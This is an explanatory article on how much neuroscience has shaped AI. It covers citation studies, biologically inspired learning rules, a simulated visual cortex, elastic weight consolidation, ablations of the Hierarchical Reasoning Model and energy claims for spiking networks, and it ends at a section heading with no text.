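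The finding about classical concepts fits the history of neural networks, whose founders used physiology from 1965 or earlier. Duarte also writes that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery". Duarte still considers biology relevant, arguing on a personal website that biological constraints at every level should guide computational models, and listing brain-inspired AI among the group's research. The essay's call to widen the bridge probably comes more from that outlook than from the counts. A narrow bridge could mean that AI researchers are missing useful biology, or that they have already taken most of what they can use.

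Tools may dominate citation counts partly because of how scientists cite. A neuroscientist who uses a program to sort brain scans normally names it in the methods section. An engineer who connects each artificial neuron to a small patch of an image is using an idea from Hubel and Wiesel's research on the visual cortex, but has little reason to cite it. Tools therefore tend to receive more citations per use than concepts do, so citation counts exaggerate the flow of tools relative to concepts.

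The Transmitter also published two commentaries on the analysis. One argues that the absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is substantial and rising, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. The other argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence. It proposes tracing the history through the people who carried ideas between the fields, a method it describes as less quantitative.

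Parallels between AI and biology are weak evidence of influence. Temporal-difference learning closely parallels the activity of dopamine neurons, but Sutton and Barto developed it before anyone noticed the similarity. The arguments about absolute numbers and about people are stronger.

### How a share can fall while a count rises

A topic's share of a field falls whenever the field grows faster than the topic. Suppose researchers publish 20,000 AI papers in one year, and 1,000 of them draw on neuroscience (these numbers are invented). If the neuro-inspired papers then increase by 20% a year and all AI papers by 35%, the neuro-inspired share falls from 5% to about 4.4% after one year, although the number of neuro-inspired papers rises to 1,200.

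| Year (invented figures) | All AI papers | Neuro-inspired papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 27,000 | 1,200 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 49,208 | 1,728 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 89,681 | 2,488 | 2.8% |

Each year the share is multiplied by 1.20/1.35, or about 0.89. After five years there are about two and a half times as many neuro-inspired papers, but their share is little more than half what it was.

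Something similar has happened among countries. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, counted English-language articles that combine AI and neuroscience. Between 2019 and 2024, output grew by 57% in the United States, 144% in China and 254% in India. American researchers therefore published more of these articles in 2024 than in 2019, but a smaller share of the three countries' total.

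Whether the number of neuro-inspired papers or their share of all papers matters more depends on who is asking. A researcher who wants colleagues, reviewers and enough papers for a workshop needs a large number, and in the table that researcher is much better off in year 5. A student who learns what AI is about by reading 40 randomly chosen papers would find, on average, two neuro-inspired ones in year 0 and about one in year 5, so biology would seem to that student to be disappearing.

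The commentary on absolute numbers doesn't contradict a finding that the link is narrow. A rising count is weak evidence, though, because counts have risen for most topics in AI. It shows that a community exists and is growing, but not that it gets more attention from the rest of the field.

### Influence carried by people

DeepMind's Atari program illustrates the other commentary's point. An analyst counting links between experience replay and neuroscience would find none in the company's 2013 paper and two in its 2015 paper, although the basic idea was the same. The 2015 paper had two new authors who had studied the hippocampus. Citations alone can't show whether biology influenced the program.

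McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, which began the study of neural networks, is an even more extreme case. It cites only works on logic, so a citation count would show no biology in it.

Tracing influence through people's careers instead of their references is also imperfect, because a career shows only what someone had the chance to use. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience, but not everything DeepMind has built came from neuroscience. The best evidence combines a person's training with a draft, an email or a recollection about where a particular idea came from, as with Bahdanau's account of attention. Such evidence is slow to collect and hard to combine into totals.

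A group of French researchers has sorted hundreds of thousands of neuroscientists by how much AI appears in their work. They did not do the same for the field of AI.

### AI's entry into neuroscience

In *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) studied how far AI had spread through neuroscience journals from 1970 to 2019. They compiled a list of 421 journals from two indexes and looked up their articles in the Microsoft Academic Knowledge Graph, a database of about 260 million publications. They kept the 855,691 papers that had at least ten references and at least ten citations. They counted a paper as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a term from a list of AI keywords.

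Only 26,374 papers did, or 3%. The AI share grew slowly at the end of the 1980s, levelled off around 1995, and rose quickly from 2007. It reached its highest level, only 10%, at the end of the period.

Fontaine and colleagues then ranked the disciplines that the AI-related papers cited each year, did the same for all the other neuroscience papers, and measured how similar the two rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity rose almost steadily over the fifty years. But the AI-related papers kept citing computer science, physics, statistics and engineering far more than the other papers did, and since the late 1980s these disciplines have moved further from the ones that all neuroscientists share. The rankings could still become more alike overall because both groups cite mostly the same disciplines.

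Of 886,074 scientists, about 188,000 (21%) had published at least one AI-related paper, but only 5,400 (0.6%) had AI in at least half of their papers. Scientists who had trained in neuroscience tended to publish few AI-related papers. Those who had trained in mathematics, computing or other technical subjects and then moved into neuroscience published many more.

To find out whether AI users mix with other neuroscientists, the team built a network in which two scientists are linked if they have written a paper together. They then shuffled the links 100 times, so that every scientist kept the same number of co-authors but the partners were random. The measure is

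z = (actual links − average links after shuffling) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the shuffled results. With invented numbers, suppose AI users share 1,000 links with non-users, and the shuffled networks average 1,500 with a spread of 50. Then z is −10, so the two groups work together much less than chance would produce. Fontaine and colleagues concluded that AI users in neuroscience have become more and more isolated since 1970.

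This gives some support to the commentary about people. Even where fields cite each other often, a small number of scientists who changed fields accounted for much of the exchange. It would be reasonable to look for a similar group in AI, of people who trained in neuroscience or psychology, and to measure how connected they are to the rest of the field.

Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, mapped the same collection of papers, extended to 2020. The language model SPECTER turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. A second program reduced each list to two numbers, making each paper a point on a flat map. A third program found groups of closely packed points, and Fontaine kept nine of these as the subfields of neuroscience.

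AI and neuroscience continued to grow together on this map, especially in research on neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's since the 1990s. But when Fontaine followed the citations between papers, she found that AI methods generally stayed in the subfield that produced them. Some of this confinement is built into the map, because SPECTER was trained on citations between papers as well as their wording, so it tends to put papers that are likely to cite each other close together.

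A conference poster, *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025), also found uneven growth. It reports that, in a sample of about 50,000 papers, AI research grew by 18% a year in neuroinformatics, 12% in computational neuroscience and 10% in brain imaging between 2015 and 2022. In cognitive and behavioural neuroscience, it had levelled off by 2013. The growth was in branches with large datasets to process, as one would expect if neuroscientists mainly want AI as a tool.

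None of these studies measures how much biology goes into AI. The numbers could be the same if every neuroscientist used AI software and no AI researcher had ever read about neurons. Nobody could use Fontaine's data to measure it either, because the collection consists of neuroscience journal articles, while AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences and as preprints. The figures show that the two fields can grow closer in their publications while most of their researchers stay apart.

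### Ideas too well known to cite

Scientists stop citing an idea once they can assume that every reader knows it. Early users cite the original study, later ones cite a textbook or a review, and eventually people use the idea's name with no reference. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. For example, few papers that train a network by backpropagation still cite the 1986 paper that made the method famous.

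Suppose 100 papers a year use an idea from neuroscience, and 80 of them cite the original experiment. Thirty years later, 10,000 papers a year use the idea and 100 cite the experiment. Use has grown a hundredfold, but citations have grown by only a quarter. An analyst who looked only at citations would conclude that the idea's influence had grown only modestly.

The use of a term can decline in the same way. The Transmitter's *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map* (2025) tracked terms in nearly 350,000 abstracts from leading neuroscience journals. Use of "action potential", the technical name for a neuron's spike, peaked in the 1980s and has declined since. Neuroscientists still believe in spikes, but research has moved towards other topics, particularly disease, and a basic fact is less likely to appear in an abstract once readers already know it.

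One remedy is to follow chains of references. A paper on medical scans may cite a popular image-recognition network, whose designers cited an earlier one, and so on back to Fukushima, who cited Hubel and Wiesel. Following the chain reveals a connection to biology that a count of direct citations would miss. But nearly any paper on neural networks leads back to McCulloch and Pitts in enough steps, whether or not it used anything biological.

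Obliteration also hides what AI took from fields other than biology. The logic in McCulloch and Pitts's paper, the physics in Hopfield's and the control theory behind backpropagation have all become common knowledge. Correcting for obliteration would raise the number of links between biology and AI, but it might not raise biology's share of the ideas AI took from other fields.

Missing citations also can't easily explain why so much of what AI takes from neuroscience is old. Researchers are most likely to leave out references to ideas that have been familiar for decades, so omissions should make classical concepts look less important than recent findings. Duarte found classical concepts prominent anyway. Many of these citations may be courtesies, since introductions to neural networks often mention Hebb or McCulloch and Pitts before moving on to something unrelated. If so, current AI uses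 less biology than the citations suggest. Either way, there is little sign that AI researchers use much recent neuroscience without citing it, except for what people may have brought with them from the field.

### The trouble with the word "neural"

Analysts often find papers on a topic by searching for keywords, which works badly when two fields use the same words for different things. Neuroscientists use "neural" to refer to nerve cells, while AI researchers usually use it to refer to programs made of artificial neurons, as in "neural machine translation".

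Imagine 10,000 AI papers, of which 200 ask biologically grounded questions. If "neural" appears in 6,000 of them, including 180 of those 200, a search for the word overstates the amount of biology thirtyfold and still misses 20 relevant papers. A narrower phrase such as "biologically plausible" might find 40 papers, all relevant, and miss the other 160. As neural networks came to dominate AI, the word "neural" also spread through the literature, which a careless analyst could mistake for a revival of interest in the brain. Names also change. Duarte notes that neural networks acquired the name "deep learning" in the mid-2000s, so some papers on them don't need the word "neural".

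The same confusion affects counts of AI in neuroscience. In a neuroscience abstract, "neural network" may refer to living tissue, and "reinforcement learning" may refer to how a rat learns. One of the indexes that Fontaine and colleagues used labels the journal *Neurocomputing* as both neuroscience and computer science, and the other labels it only as computer science. They included the journal and saw it as adding breadth, but it mostly publishes machine learning research, so it added papers that have little to do with brains and often contain AI keywords. Even the 10% peak may therefore overstate how much neuroscientists were using AI.

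The choice of search terms also changes the result. "Deep learning" appeared in 1.5% of the 2024 neuroscience abstracts that The Transmitter examined, compared with 6.2% for Alzheimer's disease. Fontaine and colleagues found 10% for AI in 2019, but they used a long list of terms and a different set of journals. Neither figure for AI is wrong, but putting them on one graph would suggest that AI had declined sharply in neuroscience while it was spreading elsewhere.

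A language model can help by judging how a paper uses a word. The team behind the conference poster searched for neuroscience papers that mention AI, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them by title and abstract into five branches of neuroscience and a sixth class, "Unrelated to Neuroscience". They needed the sixth class because the keywords were too unreliable to exclude papers from other fields. The same method could separate biological from ordinary uses of "neural" in AI papers, if someone checked a sample of the model's decisions by hand.

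### Which baseline the counts can address

Whether biological questions are underrepresented depends on whether the comparison is with their past share of AI research, with biology's share of productive ideas, or with demand. Citation counts don't measure demand. They cover only published papers, so they leave out biological questions that students dropped because nobody seemed interested, and submissions that reviewers rejected.

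Citation counts are also a poor guide to which ideas were productive. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) calls citations "an imperfect measure of scientific value". The problem is worse between fields, where a citation may mark a method that the whole paper depends on or just a polite mention in the introduction. Even an accurate record of what AI researchers borrowed would not show whether it made their systems work better. Finding that out requires an experiment that removes the borrowed part.

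These methods are suited to only one comparison, which is with the past. An analyst would need the share of AI papers' references that go to neuroscience each year, with conference papers included and the different meanings of "neural" separated. Duarte's analysis, unlike the Fontaine studies, at least concerns change over time. But a link could gain momentum and still shrink as a share of a faster-growing field, so momentum alone doesn't show whether biological questions are underrepresented compared with their past. A falling share would also need careful interpretation, because some of the fall would come from researchers who still use old biological ideas but no longer cite them.

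## Experiments that add biological features to AI systems

Researchers usually test whether a biological idea improves an AI system by running an ablation, in which they build two versions of the system that differ in one part and compare their scores. A fair comparison is hard to arrange because a new part usually adds parameters or computation, either of which can raise a score, and because people tend to tune their own design more carefully than its rival.

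Even a perfect ablation measures only how much one feature contributes to one system at one size, so it can't measure how useful biological questions are to AI. Someone who tries twenty ideas from neuroscience and finds one that works may have spent the time well, and a mistaken idea about the brain can still lead to good engineering.

### Learning rules meant to replace backpropagation

Backpropagation uses exact copies of later weights to correct earlier ones, and neurons have no known way to make such copies. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) calls this the "weight transport problem".

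Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, replaces the copies with random weights that never change and sends the error back through those. Surprisingly, this works on small problems, and the two-neuron chain from the earlier account of backpropagation shows why. The chain has an input of 1, weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and a correct output of 2. Backpropagation uses w₂ to correct w₁. Feedback alignment instead uses a fixed random number, say −0.7, which has the wrong sign.

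With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ therefore moves the wrong way, and after 11 corrections the output has fallen to about −1.66. But w₂ still learns correctly from the signal it receives, which is now negative. Each correction therefore lowers w₂, and the fifteenth takes it below zero. From then on the feedback weight of −0.7 has the right sign, and after 20 corrections the forward weights have adapted to the random feedback and the output is 1.95.

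In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested biologically motivated learning rules on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They concentrated on target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. A separate set of connections, trained to run each layer in reverse, computes the targets from the correct answer. The team chose network designs that suited target propagation and tuned every method separately, so the comparison favoured the biological methods. They also gave up shared weights, since neurons can't share them.

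Without shared weights, backpropagation misclassified about 71% of the ImageNet test images, feedback alignment about 93%, and the best version of target propagation about 98%. With shared weights, backpropagation's error was about 64%, so removing weight sharing raised the error much less than replacing backpropagation did. Bartunov and colleagues called their results "largely negative", but they were trying to explain the brain, and they pointed out that brains also have evolved structure and other kinds of plasticity. A rule that fails on ImageNet could therefore still be part of how people learn.

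Better results followed within months. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested sign-symmetry, in which the feedback weights have the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. Sign-symmetry came close to matching backpropagation on ImageNet. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues let the feedback weights learn to match the forward ones, and nearly closed the remaining gap. These methods improved as they became more like backpropagation, which is awkward for anyone hoping to find a better learning rule in biology.

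Language models have been harder still. In 2022 Matthew Filipovich and colleagues trained transformers with direct feedback alignment, which sends the final error straight to every layer. They found no compute budget at which the possible savings made up for the worse predictions.

The best recent results are advances on modest tasks. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of up to 128 layers on simple image classification by predictive coding, in which each layer learns from the gap between its activity and another layer's prediction of it. The same year, Sankar Vinayak and Gopalakrishnan Srinivasan reported 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using equilibrium propagation. Their network settles once freely and once with a nudge towards the right answer, and the difference between the two states determines how each weight changes.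 Backpropagation did about equally well on a similar network. Work on direct feedback alignment also continues, for example in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026).

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, survey the field and find that networks have become much more varied, but the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to hardware, because graphics processors are built for large blocks of dense arithmetic, and sparse, local updates waste much of their capacity. A biological learning rule might therefore work better on different hardware, but none has replaced backpropagation in a leading AI model on existing machines.

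### A simulated visual cortex

Someone who knows an image classifier's weights can calculate a change to a photograph that no person would notice but that makes the classifier label a dog as a toaster. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues tested whether a more brain-like first stage would make classifiers less vulnerable to such changes.

They replaced the first layer of standard networks with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. The model has 512 channels, half based on Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells and half on their complex cells. They drew the channels' preferred angles and sizes from measurements of neurons in macaque monkeys, then added random noise resembling the variation in real neurons' firing. The model stays fixed while the rest of the network trains on ImageNet as usual.

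The table compares a popular network, ResNet-50, with and without the simulated cortex. The last column shows results for adversarial training, the engineers' standard defence, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it.

| Accuracy on | Ordinary network | With simulated cortex | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 75.6% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Photographs altered to fool the network | 16.4% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
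| Photographs with blur, noise or similar damage | 38.8% | 40.0% | 32.3% |

Adding the simulated cortex protected against adversarial attacks almost as well as adversarial training did, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs much less. Few biological additions have performed this well in a controlled comparison with a strong engineering method.

The team's ablations make it harder to credit biology for the model's resistance to attack. Removing the noise sharply reduced that resistance, but improved accuracy on unaltered and damaged images. Much of the resistance therefore came from the noise, and engineers were already using random noise as a defence without drawing on data from monkeys. The noise in the model did have a biological source, but its usefulness does not depend on that source.

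The attacks were also weak by current standards. When the team limited the change to each pixel, they allowed at most 1/255 of the brightness range, whereas researchers now usually test ImageNet networks with changes four times as large. In 2023 Chang Liu and colleagues used adversarial training on a large vision transformer with no model of the cortex, and it kept about 60% accuracy against attacks of that size and 79% on unaltered photographs. That network was much bigger than ResNet-50, so we can't tell from its score what a simulated cortex would have added. In 2024 Marques and colleagues placed a model of the retina and thalamus, the stages before the cortex, in front of their original model. They reported further gains in robustness, including when they combined it with ordinary training techniques. The simulated cortex still seems to improve robustness, but other methods hold the record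 scores.

### Protecting old memories

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to stop neural networks from forgetting an old task when they learn a new one. They cited experiments in which some of the dendritic spines that carry synapses grew larger when mice learned a skill. The enlarged spines persisted through later learning, and the mice retained the skill. EWC likewise makes the weights that matter most to an old task harder to change.

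After task A, the network trains on task B by minimising

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after task A, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the network's answers on task A depend on it. The constant λ sets the overall strength of protection. Each weight is in effect on a spring, and important weights have stiffer springs.

Suppose two weights both equal 1 after training on task A, with importances of 10 and 0.1. Task B's error is half the sum of their squares, so it is lowest when both are 0. With λ = 1, the best compromise for each weight is F/(1 + F), where F is its importance. The more important weight falls only to 0.91, while the other falls to 0.09.

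As a control, Kirkpatrick's group tested a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) that resisted changes to every weight equally. On handwritten digits, this version protected the old tasks but learned new ones poorly, so knowing which weights mattered did make a difference. The group also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, the network kept forgetting how to play the earlier games. EWC allowed it to keep playing several of them well, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

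EWC is only loosely analogous to biology, and its formula doesn't depend on how dendritic spines behave. It calculates each weight's importance from gradients, and the formula comes from Bayesian statistics, with the old solution serving as the starting belief for the new task.

Later tests exposed a serious limit of EWC. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias taught networks the ten digits two at a time. Networks trained with EWC scored above 98% when they were given the pair each test digit belonged to. When they had to choose among all ten digits, they recognised only the last pair and scored 20%, the same as networks with no protection against forgetting. Replaying imitations of the earlier digits, generated by a second network, raised accuracy to 91%. A method that kept some of the real examples reached about 95%.

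Replay has also been the more successful method in practice. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues updated language models by mixing a small share of old text into the new, as little as 5% in one test, and adjusting the learning rate. The updated models performed as well as models retrained from scratch on all the data. Replay has its own parallel in the hippocampus, but one hardly needs to know about it to think of showing a learner old examples again.

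*NeuroAI and Beyond* argues that the deeper problem is still that AI models stop learning once their makers release them. Looking up documents and reading a longer input, it argues, "simulate memory without implementing learning". It proposes copying the brain's division of labour between a hippocampus that learns quickly and a cortex that learns slowly. Models do lack this ability to keep learning, but ten years of work on protecting individual weights has not provided it, and engineers' workarounds have so far been more useful.

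### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most instructive recent case began in June 2025, when the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a small puzzle-solving network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) justified its design in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* with three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones. The levels work at different speeds, as seen in brain rhythms of 4 to 100 cycles a second. Connections also run in both directions, so the brain can keep refining an answer.

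The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) accordingly has a fast network for details and a slow one for planning. Each keeps a state, a long list of numbers that it revises:

fast ← f_L(fast + slow + puzzle)  and  slow ← f_H(slow + fast)

The fast network runs twice, then the slow one runs once, and this cycle happens twice, for six runs in all. The model then reads an answer from the slow state. An outer loop feeds both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times. During training, the model receives a correction after every attempt and learns when to stop.

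Full backpropagation must store every intermediate state and trace the error through all of them. HRM corrects only the last run of each network and treats everything earlier as fixed. The mathematical justification is that this is a fair approximation once the states have settled. Wang and colleagues also defend it as biologically plausible, because a brain is unlikely to keep a full record of its own activity to learn from.

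Their headline result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. After training on about 1,000 examples, HRM scored 40.3%, ahead of 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. HRM has 27 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a language model has. But Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that this count leaves out about 449 million more, in a table of learned codes that identify each puzzle and its orientation and colours.

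Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the amount of variation in one direction. Activity spread equally over four directions gives a PR of 4, and activity confined to one gives 1. After training, HRM's slow state had a PR of 90 and its fast state 30, a ratio of about 3. In mice, the equivalent ratio between high and low areas is about 2.25. In an untrained HRM the two states had nearly the same PR, so the difference came from learning. It is an interesting resemblance, but Wang and colleagues concede that the evidence is correlational. It gives no reason to think that the hierarchy is what solves the puzzles.

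#### Where the score came from

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on 100 puzzles that are not available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, which the testers thought impressive for a model of its size. They then examined how HRM's components contributed to its performance.

Replacing HRM's paired networks with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, and keeping the rest of the training the same, gave a score within about five points of HRM's, even though nobody had tuned the transformer for the job. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Changing the outer loop had a much larger effect. Allowing one refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. When tested with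 a single pass, a model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

Wang and colleagues had run their own transformer baseline, which scored 21%. But it lacked both HRM's paired networks and its adaptive outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize's comparison separated the two, and it is the reason to believe that the loop accounted for most of HRM's performance.

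Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), working at an MIT centre for the study of brains and minds, reached a similar conclusion in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. When they removed the slow network and doubled the layers of the fast one, the model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21. They also noted that HRM's training shortcut closely resembles the way image generators learn to remove noise. The shortcut avoids one biologically implausible step, but they pointed out that it still needs backpropagation through the layers of each network, which is also implausible.

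#### The version without a brain

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung went further in *Less is More* (2025), where she objected that HRM relied "a bit too heavily on uncertain biological arguments" and rebuilt it without them. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network of two layers. Its slow state is the current answer, and its fast state holds intermediate work. TRM has 7 million parameters, not counting a code table like HRM's, and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. *Less is More* won first place in the ARC Prize's paper awards, according to the report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

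TRM scored 87.4% on very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM, and Jolicoeur-Martineau used these puzzles to test the parts one by one. Giving TRM separate fast and slow networks lowered its score to 82.4%. Restoring HRM's training shortcut, the feature with the best claim to biological plausibility, lowered it the most, to 56.5%.

| Part of HRM | Reason given from the brain | What the test compared | Result |
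|---|---|---|---|
| Paired slow and fast networks | Cortical areas work at different speeds | ARC Prize: an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points |
| Correcting only the last runs | Brains are unlikely to store their full history | Jolicoeur-Martineau: the shortcut or a full cycle, in TRM | 56.5% or 87.4% on Sudoku |
| Correction after each attempt | Brain rhythms control when learning happens | ARC Prize: one pass or eight | Score doubled |
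| Learned stopping | People switch between quick and careful thought | ARC Prize: a fixed 16 passes | Within a few points |

The third row complicates a simple conclusion. Wang and colleagues also gave a biological reason for the outer loop, so by their account the part that worked was brain-inspired. But their reason was about rhythms, and the loop has none. A looping transformer with learned stopping, the Universal Transformer, already existed in 2018.

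Ablations of TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a good part of its ARC score comes from solving up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, showed that HRM could fail a Sudoku with a single empty cell because its states don't reliably settle, although its training shortcut assumes they do. HRM often jumps to an answer and gets stuck there. Ren and Liu's repairs raised its Sudoku score from 55.0% to 96.9%.

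#### What survived

Part of the original idea, working at several speeds, has held up better than the first ablations suggested. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that two states worked better than one (71.9%) or seven (77.6%). Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, may have found the reason. A network with a plain single state learned over 99% of its training puzzles but solved fewer than 60% of new ones. They kept one state but made some of its numbers change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow ones. The slowest moved 1/49 of the way towards the network's latest output at each step. This beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1. Working at several speeds helps apparently because the slow numbers make it harder to memorise the training set, whereas Wang and colleagues had expected it to help with planning.

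Separate networks for the two speeds look less useful. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate networks with equal numbers of parameters. Shared networks did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and a simulation called the Game of Life. Details of training mattered far more. On arithmetic puzzles with answers outside the range seen in training, one choice of which steps to correct gave 71%, and another that corrected the same number of steps gave 18%. Neri and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding a third speed, but on their small budget almost nothing solved the puzzles, so the test is weak evidence either way.

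The hierarchy may matter more in larger models. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a billion-parameter language model, which Sapient built in 2026 on the HRM design, with transformers given equal computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, an ordinary transformer scored 40.6%. Training it only to produce answers, and letting it read each question in both directions, raised the score to 53.2%. Switching to the HRM design then raised it to 60.7%, but the same switch added only 3.1 points when the team made it before the other changes. A transformer three times as large scored 56.7% with the same computation. TRM's single shared network became unstable at a billion parameters, the reverse of what happened on Sudoku, although it was also running fewer cycles. Sapient was testing its own design, but these results are still the best evidence that the hierarchy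 has an effect. The language model also dropped the strictest form of the training shortcut, correcting up to five steps instead of two.

Ablation scores don't measure HRM's effect on other people's work. The paper's story about the brain attracted millions of views, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's better model began as an attempt to simplify HRM. The components were available years earlier, and engineers might have combined them without thinking about the cortex, but nobody had done it this well before 2025.

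### Spiking networks and brain-inspired chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and many researchers suspect this is partly because its neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes. A spiking network replaces the artificial neuron's continuous output with similar pulses. Each unit usually has a voltage that rises with its inputs and leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires and the voltage resets to zero. Suppose half the voltage leaks at every step, the threshold is 1, and the input is a steady 0.6. The voltage goes to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the unit fires on every third step. With an input of 0.4, the voltage never gets above 0.8 and the unit never fires. On suitable hardware, a unit that isn't firing uses almost no energy.

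Spiking networks are hard to train for the same reason that Rosenblatt's threshold units were. Their output jumps, and a jump has no slope that training can use. Researchers get around this with a surrogate gradient, which treats the jump as a smooth curve during training calculations, although the network still fires real spikes when it runs. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the spiking networks that scale well depend on surrogate gradients. These networks therefore resemble the brain more in how they compute than in how they learn.

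Most energy claims for spiking networks are estimates. A common one uses figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for an older generation of chips. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result takes about 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an addition alone takes 0.9. A spike is either present or absent, so processing it requires only the addition. If a network runs for four steps and each unit fires on 20% of them, each connection performs 0.8 additions on average and uses 0.72 picojoules, about a sixth of the energy for one multiplication and addition.

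But the chip also has to fetch the weight from memory, which takes about 5 picojoules even from a small store nearby. Counting one fetch for every operation, the ordinary network uses 9.6 picojoules and the spiking one 4.7, so spiking saves only about half the energy. With eight steps instead of four, the saving almost disappears. In 2024, Zhanglu Yan and colleagues did a more careful calculation for several chip designs. They found that, for a standard image network running for six steps, spikes saved energy on most of the designs only if more than 93% of units were silent at any moment.

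Energy measurements on real chips also depend on which chip is used for comparison. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues ran a program that recognises spoken keywords on Loihi, Intel's spiking chip. Loihi used about 110 times less energy per recording than a desktop graphics processor, but only about five times less than Movidius, another low-power Intel chip with no spikes. They processed one recording at a time, which favours Loihi because graphics processors are much more efficient on large batches, so the test is fair for a hearing aid but not for a data centre.

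In September 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described SpikingBrain, a large spiking language model with versions of 7 and 76 billion parameters. The team estimated that its spikes cut the energy of each multiplication by 97.7% compared with 16-bit arithmetic, and by 85.2% compared with the 8-bit arithmetic that many efficient systems already use. These estimates exclude the energy used by memory, and the team ran the model on graphics processors that can't take advantage of the spikes.

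SpikingBrain also reports a more than hundredfold speed-up in starting to answer a four-million-token input, but this comes from a form of attention that needs less computation and would work without spikes. The smaller model also started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer. SpikingBrain is good evidence that spikes can represent what a large language model has learned, but much weaker evidence that they would help a model learn it.

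A test on actual brain-inspired hardware showed a gain much smaller than 43-fold. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, Intel's second brain-inspired chip. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy use of comparable transformers on a small graphics processor. Gains of that size would still be useful in a robot or a phone.

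IBM's two chips suggest that the biological feature worth keeping was memory placed close to computation, rather than spikes. TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million spiking neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. Its 2023 successor, NorthPole, does not use spikes but still has memory right beside the circuits that compute, as a brain does. On image recognition, NorthPole processed 25 times as many pictures per joule as a graphics processor made with similar manufacturing technology. IBM changed much else between the two chips, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which fetching a weight takes more energy than multiplying by it.

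## Why researchers say biology lost its place

Few of the biological features that researchers have tested did better than ordinary engineering, and many people in AI think that is a sufficient explanation. Others blame the chips that AI runs on, the rewards for quick gains in test scores, or the distance between two fields with different goals. All of these explanations could be partly true. AI researchers lose little by ignoring biology if it has run out of useful ideas, but they may be losing a lot if chips or career incentives have kept good ideas out.

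### The Bitter Lesson

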